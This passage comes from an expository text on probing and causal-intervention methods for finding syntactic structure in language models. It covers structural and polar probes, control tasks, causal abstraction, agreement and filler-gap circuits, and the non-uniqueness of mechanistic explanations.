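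Longer sentences constrain the matrix much more. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs, and one matrix has to get all of them roughly right in thousands of sentences. Hewitt and Manning tried this on newspaper text with two models of the time, ELMo and BERT. BERT is a transformer that uses the words on both sides of each position, and ELMo has an older design. They recovered 82.5% of the correct links from the best BERT layer and 77.0% from ELMo. Linking each word to the next gets 48.9% right, and they recovered 59.8% from a version of ELMo that combined the words with random weights. A separate probe, trained on BERT's activations to predict how far each word is from the root, identified the root in about 90% of sentences.

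These results favor the view that training gave the states a tree-like arrangement over the alternative that the probe built the trees from the words and their order. The arrangement is also compact, since matrices that reduced the 1,024 numbers in each vector to 64 or 128 did about as well as larger ones.

### Reading the type of a relation

In "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", each noun is one link from the verb, so the structural probe's distances don't show who is chasing whom. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) adds this information by using angles as well as distances.

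After we apply $B$ in the small case, the arrow from "chase" to "dogs" is (1, 0) and the arrow from "chase" to "cats" is (0, 1), so they are at right angles. If subjects always lay in the first direction from their verbs and objects in the second, the direction of an arrow would tell us the relation. A convenient measure is the cosine of the angle between two arrows $x$ and $y$:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert}$$

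It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The polar probe is a single matrix trained to make squared distances match the distances in the tree, and to give arrows for the same type of relation a cosine of 1 with each other and arrows for different types a cosine of 0. To classify a new arrow, the probe compares it with the average arrow for each type. A strongly negative cosine means that the type is right but the head is at the other end.

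Diego-Simón and colleagues trained polar probes on BERT and two larger left-to-right models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using sentences from the web. They measured how often two arrows for the same relation pointed in more similar directions than two arrows for different relations. Guessing would score 50%. The polar probe scored 95% and the structural probe 74%. A polar probe trained on a network with random weights scored 50%, so the probe alone didn't produce the higher score.

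The unprocessed states scored 80%, however, probably because words of the same category lie close together. An arrow from a noun to "the" almost certainly marks the relation between a noun and its determiner, whatever the sentence. Part of the probe's success may therefore come from word categories rather than from anything the network computed about the sentence. The probe scored 70.2% for BERT and 62.9% for Llama 2 on a stricter measure, which counts a link only if its words, direction and type are all correct.

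The polar probe supports an interpretation with labeled relations over one with bare links, but it doesn't support dependency trees over constituency trees, because it wasn't used to look for constituents. The paper notes that one could probe for phrase structure in the same way. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) did look for constituents in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, using standard probes and the phrases marked in the Penn Treebank.

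### Arbitrary labels as a control

A probe trained on a treebank might get its answers mostly from the treebank's labels rather than from the network's activations. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to match the vector for "walk" with the label "verb". The probe would usually be right, even if nothing in the vector reflected how "walk" functions in the sentence.

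*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how easily a probe can memorize. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "dogs" might always be labeled 7 and "the" always 31. The network couldn't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing which word goes with which label. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one.

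These were their results for parts of speech, using ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A hidden layer lets a probe combine the numbers in more complicated ways. All three probes are equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on nonsense labels. When the task was to find each word's head, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on real heads and 93.0% on arbitrary ones, such as "always choose the last word of the sentence". We can therefore learn very little about the network from the probe's success with real heads.

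Researchers still use this check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, presents it as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. But selectivity also depends on the network being probed. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on arbitrary labels fell substantially when a network with random weights replaced the trained one. So a probe may do well on arbitrary labels partly because the trained network makes words easy to tell apart.

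Control tasks help rule out interpretations that get their structure from the probe, much as function W got all its trees from a parser. They don't help choose between the matrices $B$ and $B'$, because both are linear and use the same two numbers from each state. The rival interpretations that matter for syntax are systematic, unlike the arbitrary labels in a control task, which no grammarian would propose.

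### What a perfect probe would find

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether an accurate probe had found structure in the states or had learned the task by itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reply that there is no difference. They define the aim of probing as measuring how much information a network's states $R$ carry about a linguistic property $T$:

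$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is our uncertainty about the property before we see the states, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The most accurate probe gives the best estimate of $H(T \mid R)$, so on this view we should always use it, however complicated it is.

This definition has an awkward consequence. Let $S$ be the sentence. The network computes its states from the sentence, and no computation can add information about $T$, so $I(T; R) \le I(T; S)$. But two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same series of vectors. In principle, then, we can work out the sentence from the states, which gives $I(T; S) \le I(T; R)$. Together these imply

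$$I(T; R) = I(T; S)$$

The network's internal states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, so we would learn about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

The argument works for any property $T$. If a sentence determines both its dependency tree and its constituency tree, a perfect probe can recover either one. The same is true of C and C*, the rival groupings from the first toy network, and of trees that nobody has ever defended. So the information in the states can't be a reason to prefer one rival over another, because it is enough to recover any of them.

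Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much context contributes in practice. In eleven languages, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The initial uncertainty about the type of relation between an English word and its head was 4.48 bits. The fastText vectors of the two words reduced it to 1.00, and BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.45. The gain from context was largest in English, but even there the two words alone supplied most of the information.

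The theorem assumes a probe of unlimited power and vectors of unlimited precision, whereas the later layers of a network have limited power and work with vectors of limited precision. Their use of a piece of information depends on how easily they can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and suggest that future work should measure ease of extraction, but they don't offer a measure.

We could distinguish between rival trees by how easy they are to extract, since one may require a much larger probe than another. But ease depends on the operations we allow, just as the length of Chomsky's rule for the English auxiliary depended on whether he used parentheses or rings. Linear maps are a natural choice because transformers apply many of them, but they are only part of what a layer does. The structural probe also assumes that squared distances represent distances in a tree.

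### Two ways of drawing dependency trees

*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) tests two rival syntactic formalisms directly. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words to each other and attaches grammatical words to them, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives grammatical words a more central place.

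In the UD analysis of "Dogs have chased cats from the barn", the root is "chased", which links directly to "barn", and "from" depends on "barn". In SUD, the root is "have", "chased" depends on "have", "from" depends on "chased", and "barn" depends on "from". The SUD tree is therefore taller, with four links on its longest path down from the root (ending at "the"), compared with two in the UD tree.

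The researchers trained structural probes on BERT and ELMo in 13 languages, once with UD trees and once with the same sentences converted to SUD. They combined the distance probe with the probe for a word's depth to get trees with heads, and counted how many words had the right head. On average, the UD probes scored 3 percentage points higher on BERT's seventh layer and 4 points higher when they could use all the layers. The advantage hardly changed when the researchers cut every treebank to the size of the smallest, 3,664 sentences.

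The average hides large differences between languages:

| Language | Average height, UD | Average height, SUD | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 4.40 | 8.18 | UD, by 10 points or more in the best layers |
| Italian | 4.21 | 6.28 | UD, by 10 points or more in the best layers |
| Korean | 3.86 | 4.07 | Neither clearly |
| Turkish | 3.01 | 3.37 | Neither clearly |

UD's advantage was largest in languages where SUD trees were much taller than UD trees. Across the 13 languages, the correlation between this extra height and UD's advantage was 0.82 (1 would be a perfect correlation).

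There are two possible explanations for this. BERT may link content words directly, while SUD trees are taller because they put grammatical words in between. Or structural probes may be worse at reproducing tall trees, whatever the network does. Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers on top of BERT, which found the right head for 89.9% of words with UD and 89.6% with SUD, not a significant difference. So SUD trees are harder for the structural probe but not harder to predict in general, which is consistent with both explanations. One could try to distinguish them by inventing a formalism whose trees are as flat as UD's but whose heads are linguistically arbitrary. If the probe did well on that too, UD's advantage would come mostly from the shape of its trees.

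The study therefore gives UD some support over SUD, assuming the structural probe reads states the way the network does. Choosing a preposition or its noun as the head changes the distances between words, since "chased" and "barn" are one link apart in UD and two in SUD. Probing for distances therefore doesn't avoid that choice, although Hewitt and Manning adopted the method partly for that purpose. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) warns that the formalism a researcher uses for probing may affect the conclusions about a model's syntax.

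Buder-Gröndahl's *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?* examines perturbed masking, a method that derives trees from BERT without using a treebank. It hides words from BERT and measures how much this changes BERT's states at other words. The resulting structures for English differed from Universal Dependencies (UD) in several major ways, and the differences had no counterpart in linguistic theory. This counts against the idea that BERT contains UD trees. But it doesn't show that the new structures are BERT's own grammar, because this method also needs a rule for turning its measurements into trees, and a different rule might give different trees.

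### Probes on controlled sentences

Most links between words in treebank sentences are short and easy, so a probe's good average score can hide systematic mistakes. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested structural and polar probes on 80,000 artificial sentences as well as natural ones. They varied how far apart two linked words were, how deeply the link was nested in the tree, and how predictable the words were.

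The distance between linked words strongly affected the probes' accuracy. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separates the subject from its verb without adding another noun. Moving the two words three positions apart lowered accuracy on this link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nesting also mattered, and on the most deeply nested links in natural text the probes did little better than the unprocessed states. The predictability of the words had almost no effect.

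This last result favors syntax over one rival explanation, that the probes merely detect which words tend to occur together. The probes also did much better than a baseline that links neighboring words. But in fairly simple sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", they tended to wrongly link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys".

The mistake could have several causes. Most links in the training sentences join neighboring words, so the probe may have learned to favor short links too strongly. The network may store syntax in a form that no linear map can read, or it may fail to represent the structure properly. We can't tell which from a probe's errors alone, so they aren't enough to argue that the network has a different tree.

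There is some evidence that the probe's trees don't track the network's behavior. The probes made more mistakes when the nearby noun matched the subject in number, as in "The key to the cabinet is", even though a matching noun raises the probability that models give to the correct verb form, according to earlier studies that Diego-Simón and colleagues cite. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, found more generally that accuracy in probing for syntax fails to explain how well models do on targeted tests of it. If a tree doesn't help us predict what a model will do with a sentence, a high probing score is a weak reason to attribute that tree to the model.

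### What 337 studies have found

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, up to July 2025. They sorted the articles' 3,074 results into eleven kinds of phenomena. Most research concerned trees, agreement, parts of speech, word order and hierarchical structure. Phenomena that involve meaning as well as form, such as negation, ellipsis and what pronouns refer to, got much less attention. English was the only language in 69% of the articles, and BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results.

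Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues note that researchers may be less likely to publish failures, but still conclude that the models encode a nontrivial amount of syntax. The results are strong evidence that the models encode some syntax, but much weaker evidence for any particular syntactic tree, because a study could count as a success without showing that a rival analysis would have done worse.

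The review also found that models' accuracy varied with the phenomenon. They were good at agreement, for example, but worse at negation. The success rate of probing studies, however, hardly varied across phenomena. This is roughly what we would expect from Pimentel and colleagues' argument, since the information is in the states whether or not the model uses it well. Only 19% of the studies changed a model's states to see the effect, a method discussed in the next section.

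### Grammaticality without a tree

A probe can also look for a property that doesn't involve a tree. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network's states distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. An obvious alternative interpretation is that the states reflect only how probable a sentence is, since models learn by predicting words. Grammaticality and probability can differ. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, and many grammatical sentences are so unusual that nobody has written them.

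The researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few words. For each of six models with between 1 and 9 billion weights, they trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the model's internal state at the end of the sentence. The important test came afterwards, on sentences written by linguists with subtler errors, such as the pair "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself".

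With Gemma 2 9B, the probe gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in 88% of such English pairs, while the model's own probabilities, adjusted for length, were higher for that sentence in 75%. The probe also worked fairly well in languages it wasn't trained on. It scored 75% on Chinese, compared with 62% for the probabilities, but was slightly behind on Dutch, at 84% compared with 86%. In English, it did worse than the probabilities on sentences with ellipsis, at 74% compared with 82%.

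When both sentences of a pair were grammatical but one was implausible, the probabilities distinguished them better than the probe did. Across the six models, the probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the probabilities, between 0.09 and 0.47. These results favor the interpretation that the states separate grammaticality from likelihood to some extent. Still, the states carry information about both, since another linear probe could recover much of the variation in the probabilities.

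A grammaticality score doesn't help to choose between syntax trees. It applies to a whole sentence, so it can't distinguish weakly equivalent grammars any better than a list of acceptable sentences can.

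## Testing an interpretation by intervening on the states

A probe can recover a syntax tree from a network's states even if the network never uses that tree. To find out what the network uses, researchers change part of a state and check whether the output changes as their interpretation predicts. These tests have given linguists fairly good evidence about how models handle agreement and questions. They have also shown that several explanations of the same network can easily pass.

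### One swap, step by step

Suppose we think a network chooses between "is" and "are" with a simple algorithm. The algorithm works out whether the subject is singular or plural, stores the answer in a variable called N, and outputs the verb that matches N. To test this, we have to say which part of the network's state is N. Here is another invented network with two numbers in each state. The states are those at "cabinet", where the network has to predict the verb:

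| Text so far | State $(h_1, h_2)$ | $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$ | $0.8h_1 - 0.6h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | (1, 3) | 3 | −1 |
| The keys to the cabinet | (0, 10) | 8 | −6 |
| The key to the cabinet, after the swap | (4, 7) | 8 | −1 |

We hypothesize that N corresponds to the third column, where a low value means singular and a high value means plural. We run the network on "The key to the cabinet", and just before it predicts the verb, we replace the 3 with the 8 from the other sentence and leave the last column at −1. Converting back to the original two numbers gives (4, 7), and the network continues from there. The matching change in the algorithm, setting N to plural, makes it output "are". If the network now prefers "are" too, although the text contains "key", our hypothesis has passed one test.

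Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Some swaps should make no difference. For example, if we take the new value from "The key to the cabinets", the network should still prefer "is", because N is singular in both sentences. If it switches to "are", the state we swapped probably encodes the number of the nearest noun, not of the subject.

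The general relation between the network and the algorithm is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give each variable in the algorithm its own group of the network's numbers, with no overlap between groups, and a rule for translating the group's values into the variable's values. They ignore any numbers left over. Let $\tau$ be the whole translation, $i$ an intervention on the network, and $\omega(i)$ the matching intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that has a match,

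$$\tau(\text{network after } i) = \text{algorithm after } \omega(i)$$

One of their examples is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Given 3 and 5, it computes how much the first exceeds the second (0, because it doesn't), how much the second exceeds the first (2), and their sum (8), then adds these three results and halves the total to get 5. The abstraction drops the sum and reduces the two differences to a single yes-or-no variable, whether the first number is at least as large as the second. It outputs the first number if the answer is yes and the second if it is no. The abstraction leaves out most of the arithmetic but still predicts the effects of the interventions correctly, as we would want from an explanation.

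A language model rarely stores a variable like N in its own separate group of numbers. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a function that matches parts of a network's state to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a reversible function that turns each state into an equally long list of new numbers. In the table, the alignment map turns (1, 3) into (3, −1), and the first new number plays the role of N.

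Researchers don't know in advance that the right weights are 0.6 and 0.8, so they find them by training, using a method called distributed alignment search. The method performs many swaps and adjusts the map, but not the network, until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then measure how often the outputs match on swaps that weren't used in training.

### Same answers, different steps

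A swap can distinguish two algorithms that give the same answer to every input. In a simplified version of a task used by Sutter and colleagues, the input is a string of four letters. The answer is "yes" if the first two letters match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Otherwise it is "no". One algorithm first computes whether the first two letters match, while another copies the first letter and then does everything else in a single step.

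Take AABC, for which the answer is "no", and swap in the stored variable from DDEF:

| Algorithm | Variable it stores | Value for AABC | Value for DDEF | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the first pair | Whether letters 1 and 2 match | Match | Match | No |
| Copies the first letter | Letter 1 | A | D | Yes |

If we copy D into AABC, the string effectively becomes DABC, in which neither pair matches. The two algorithms therefore disagree about this swap.

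Weakly equivalent grammars likewise generate the same strings but build them differently. To distinguish the groupings [dogs [chase cats]] and [[dogs chase] cats] in this way, we would need two algorithms, each storing a different group as a variable and using it in a later step that affects the output. The two studies of syntax below test simpler hypotheses.

### Fillers and gaps

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is understood as the object of "liked", though it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. "It was the boy that the man liked" also has a filler ("the boy") and a gap. Most linguistic theories hold that these constructions share some structure, but each also has its own peculiarities, so a network could have learned them separately.

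In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested this on seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts (the "It was the boy" type). They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and reported mainly on the version with 1.4 billion weights. Their sentences came in pairs, such as "I know who the man liked", after which a model should predict a period, and "I know that the man liked", after which it should predict a word like "him".

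At each layer and word position, they trained an alignment map with a single direction, as in the third column of the table above. The training goal was that swapping along this direction would make the model expect a period where it would have expected "him", or the reverse. They then tested the same direction on constructions that weren't used to train it. If the model handles questions and clefts separately, a direction learned from questions should have little effect on clefts.

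The swaps worked on the new constructions. At every word position in single-clause sentences, their effect was significantly larger than in either of two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other used pairs that end in "the man ran" and "the man liked", where the model has to choose between a period and "him" but there is no filler. Without the second control, the direction might simply have meant "expect a period". The larger Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, gave similar results.

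This is good evidence for a shared mechanism, and it comes from sentences that weren't used to choose the direction. But we can't use it to decide which theory of the mechanism is right, because we would expect questions and clefts to behave alike whether the grammar moves "who" from the end of the clause to the front or links "who" directly to "liked".

Other results fit the standard theories less well. Swaps had larger effects when both fillers were animate ("who") or both inanimate ("what"), even within one construction, though accounts of English fillers and gaps usually don't involve animacy. Boguraev and colleagues compare this effect to the lexical boost in humans, who tend to reuse a sentence structure more when its words are repeated too. They leave open whether the model has a noisy version of a clean human rule or the human rule is just as noisy.

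Directions learned from frequent constructions also tended to work somewhat better on other constructions, while rare constructions tended to respond more to directions learned elsewhere. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the model learns robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuses them for rare ones. There were two exceptions. Relative clauses are the most frequent of the seven constructions but transferred poorly, and topicalization ("Actually, the boy, the man liked") is rare but gained little from the others. They explain both exceptions by how little these constructions resemble the rest. That may be right, but it is more of a hypothesis than a finding, because the explanation came after the results and covers only seven constructions.

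Finally, they took directions from one-clause sentences and tried them on longer ones, such as "I know who the man said that the boy liked". The swaps worked at "who the man", but this was almost certain, because a left-to-right model has no information yet that the sentence will be longer. The effect dropped at "said", then gradually recovered and was clear again at "liked". This only partly supports the idea that one mechanism carries the filler through any number of clauses. All the sentences were in English and came from templates.

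### How an agreement circuit changes during training

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers think produces some behavior. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit behind subject-verb agreement at many points during the training of Pythia 1B and ten separately trained copies of Pythia 410M. They mainly used pairs like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet".

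Pythia 1B learned agreement early, choosing the right verb for both sentences in 99.0% of the pairs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. By the end of training, this had fallen to 94.8%, and the mistakes were in sentences where the nearby noun differed in number from the subject.

To measure how much a circuit contributes, the researchers first calculated how strongly the model prefers the right verb:

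$$G = \text{average of } \log \frac{p(\text{right verb})}{p(\text{wrong verb})}$$

In the fully trained model, $G$ was 3.48, which makes the right verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. They then did two things to the circuit:

- They replaced its activations with their average values, which removes the information about number. $G$ fell to 0.76, so the circuit was $(3.48 - 0.76)/3.48 = 78\%$ necessary.
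- They swapped in its activations from the other sentence of the pair. Swapping the subject itself would take $G$ to −3.48. Swapping the circuit took it to −2.29, so the circuit was $(3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48) = 83\%$ sufficient.

The circuit that gave these figures has only 18 neurons (single units in the feed-forward modules), about one in 6,000 of those in the part of the network they examined, and one attention head (one of several attention computations that a block runs in parallel). Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They are highly active for plural nouns, but about as active for singular nouns as for words that aren't nouns. The head then carries the information to the position before the verb, where the other eight neurons affect which verb the model predicts.

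This favors the hypothesis that the model copies the subject's number to the verb over the hypothesis that it uses the nearest noun. But in "The key to the cabinet", the subject is also the first noun, so the model might instead be copying the first noun's number. The circuit also worked on sentences with relative clauses, but those don't help much if they begin with their subjects too. The 80 examples from Wikipedia are more useful, because subjects in ordinary text often come after other nouns. On these examples, the circuit was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient. It failed on sentences with an added adverb. Like other tests of agreement, this one doesn't help us choose between dependency and constituency trees.

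The circuit changed during training, although the behavior hardly did. Early on, two heads in the last block of Pythia 1B carried the subject's grammatical number. By step 18,000, a head two blocks earlier had become the most important, and over time most of the neurons switched to working with it. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

So two interpretations can agree that the network copies the subject's number to the verb, disagree about where it does so, and each be right at a different time. Somebody who looked only at the model's verb choices wouldn't have noticed the change.

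Yao and colleagues say they made several judgment calls in constructing the final circuit. They started with 21 candidate neurons, a few chosen by hand, and removed three that made little difference. They don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

Researchers usually stop looking once they find a circuit with a high score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for others too, using a network small enough to check every possible circuit. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

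It is easy to see how a single unit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs:

| Inputs | Activation | "On" means above 0.5 | "On" means above 1.5 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unit computes OR with the lower threshold and AND with the higher one. The rest of the network limits our choice. If the only other unit computes AND, this one has to be OR, because two ANDs could not distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1), which is necessary for computing XOR. But each spare unit gives us more choices. If the network contains a second copy of our unit, we can call both copies OR, or call either one AND and the other OR.

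Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error by themselves. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations like AND and OR. The researchers also started with two algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to look for places in the network where each could be implemented. They counted a match only if its accuracy was 100%, and found 159, including some for each algorithm.

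Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four operations. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

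These totals overstate how many explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can contain the same mechanism twice, and then both explanations are partly right.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the simplest case. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, P and Q, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If we remove Q, the output is still always correct, so P alone is a perfect circuit. Q alone is also a perfect circuit, as are both together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but not P or Q, and no reasonable preference could break the tie, because the two units are exactly alike.

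We can settle the matter by intervening on the states. If we give the network a 0 and set P to 1, it outputs 1, whereas someone who thinks that only Q matters would have expected 0. If we set Q to 1 instead, it again outputs 1, whereas someone who thinks that only P matters would have expected 0. Only the explanation that uses both P and Q predicts both results. The tie between P and Q was a case of underdetermination that arose because we had asked too few questions.

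This doesn't explain away all of Méloux and colleagues' results, since two different algorithms for XOR reached 100% on interchange interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also points out that its example is easy because we know which interventions will help. In a large network, where a spare mechanism may become active only in some contexts, finding such interventions is an open problem.

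### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues proved something stronger. If there are no limits on the alignment map, then under five conditions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different states, in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible output.
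- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The second condition also appeared in Pimentel and colleagues' argument about probes, and it has a similar effect here. If every sentence has its own state, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the sentence from its state. The map can then split the state into two parts, one containing the algorithm's value for N and the other a label for the sentence.

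To perform a swap, we take "plural" from another sentence and combine it with the label for "The key to the cabinet". No sentence produces this combination by itself, so we are free to choose which state the map assigns to it. By the third condition, the network outputs "are" from some state, and we choose that one. We do the same for every other combination. The combinations can be listed because the inputs can, and there are enough states to give each combination its own. The map then has perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, whatever the network was doing.

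All the decisions here come from the map, as they did for Putnam's rock and for the network that stored a list of 100 sentences under code numbers. Unlike those maps, this one passes the causal test that researchers use. The next section considers philosophers' doubts about how much the theorem shows.

A proof that a map exists doesn't imply that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm stores whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and then picks the name that occurs only once.

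They trained non-linear maps on Pythia models with between 31 and 410 million weights, some fully trained and some with the random weights they had before training. The random models can't do the task, but the maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on them at every size. The maps also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

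The results depended on how complicated the map was. For Pythia 410M, which begins to learn the task at around step 3,000, they were roughly as follows:

| Alignment map | Random weights | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, eight layers | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Non-linear, one or two layers | Not perfect | Perfect |
| Linear | Poor | Close to perfect |

As training went on, simpler and simpler maps were enough. This suggests a way to defend the method. If a linear map succeeds only once the model has learned the task, its success probably reflects something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but say they can't justify it formally. Even linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, so the maps may have learned part of the task.

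The choice of map also affects what we conclude about where a variable is. In the four-letter task, run with vectors in place of letters, linear maps placed the comparison of the first pair in the early layers of a small network and did much worse in the third layer. With non-linear maps the difference disappeared. The algorithm that copies the first letter stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, with every map tried. Further experiments suggested that this was because the non-linear maps were too small, so the low score is weak evidence for the rival algorithm.

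The non-linear maps did have low accuracy in one test, where the sentences contained none of the names used in training. Like an incomplete table of code numbers, they were little use for cases they hadn't been trained on.

The theorem doesn't seriously weaken the studies of syntax. Boguraev and colleagues allowed only one direction per state, which is about as simple as a map can be, and tested it on constructions it hadn't been trained on. The theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary algorithm could pass such a test. But limiting ourselves to simple maps means assuming that networks store grammar in a simple way, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which networks store information non-linearly. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because linear maps may miss some of what a network represents, while more flexible maps may find structure the network doesn't have.

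### How much depends on the analyst

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The researchers hadn't corrected for the number of spots they checked, and a few will always look significant by chance.

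In the paper's comparison, networks with random weights, already a familiar baseline for probes, play the part of the salmon. Suppose we repeat an analysis on $B$ random networks, and $k$ of them score at least as high as the trained one. The probability of such a result by chance is then about

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random networks, none of which does as well as the trained one, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. In the paper's test of probes for parts of speech in BERT, only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the word vectors. The non-linear maps would have failed the same test, because they did perfectly on random models.

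Comparing against random networks doesn't catch every kind of error. Two explanations may both do far better on the trained network than on any random one and still contradict each other. In that case, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, instead of only the one the method happened to return.

The circuit that an analysis finds can depend on the details of the method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes a circuit as a joint product of the model and the procedure, because researchers have to choose the sample of inputs, how to disturb the network, and the cutoff for including a component. It notes that researchers seldom report how much their circuits would vary with these choices.

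Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured the variation in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the same task of working out who receives something in a sentence with two names. Mahale collected published settings for seven choices that an analyst has to make and ran all 15,840 workable combinations. A little under half (7,561) produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of these circuits shared 4% or less of their connections.

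Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components are involved. Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, was that the behavior depends on many components, mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28%, was that it depends on a few components, mainly in the late layers.

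Part of this disagreement comes from circuit size, since an analyst who asks for a circuit with ten connections will describe something different from one who asks for 1,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and looked only at which layers they pointed to, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. The method therefore does find something in the network, but two competent people using it could still easily contradict each other.

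The 73% figure may be too pessimistic. A setting that makes sense in its original study may be a bad choice when combined with others, and careful analysts would avoid some of the combinations. More than half of the circuits also came from one of the four measures of success, because most candidates failed the other three. Standardizing the measure reduced the disagreement to 59%, a larger drop than standardizing any other single choice produced. The study covers one model and one task.

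### From small networks to large ones

Most of the evidence that explanations aren't unique comes from networks far smaller than a modern language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at larger scales, but think anyone who believes this has to show why. In their experiments, larger networks had more explanations, but networks that had to learn more had fewer. A language model is much larger and also has to learn much more, so we can't tell from networks with a few units which effect would be stronger.

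They also checked one larger network, which has two layers of 128 units and distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, so they searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduce what those layers do. If the earlier layers contain at least one working circuit, each of the 3,209 can complete it, so the whole network has at least that many. This network is still much simpler than a model that handles language.

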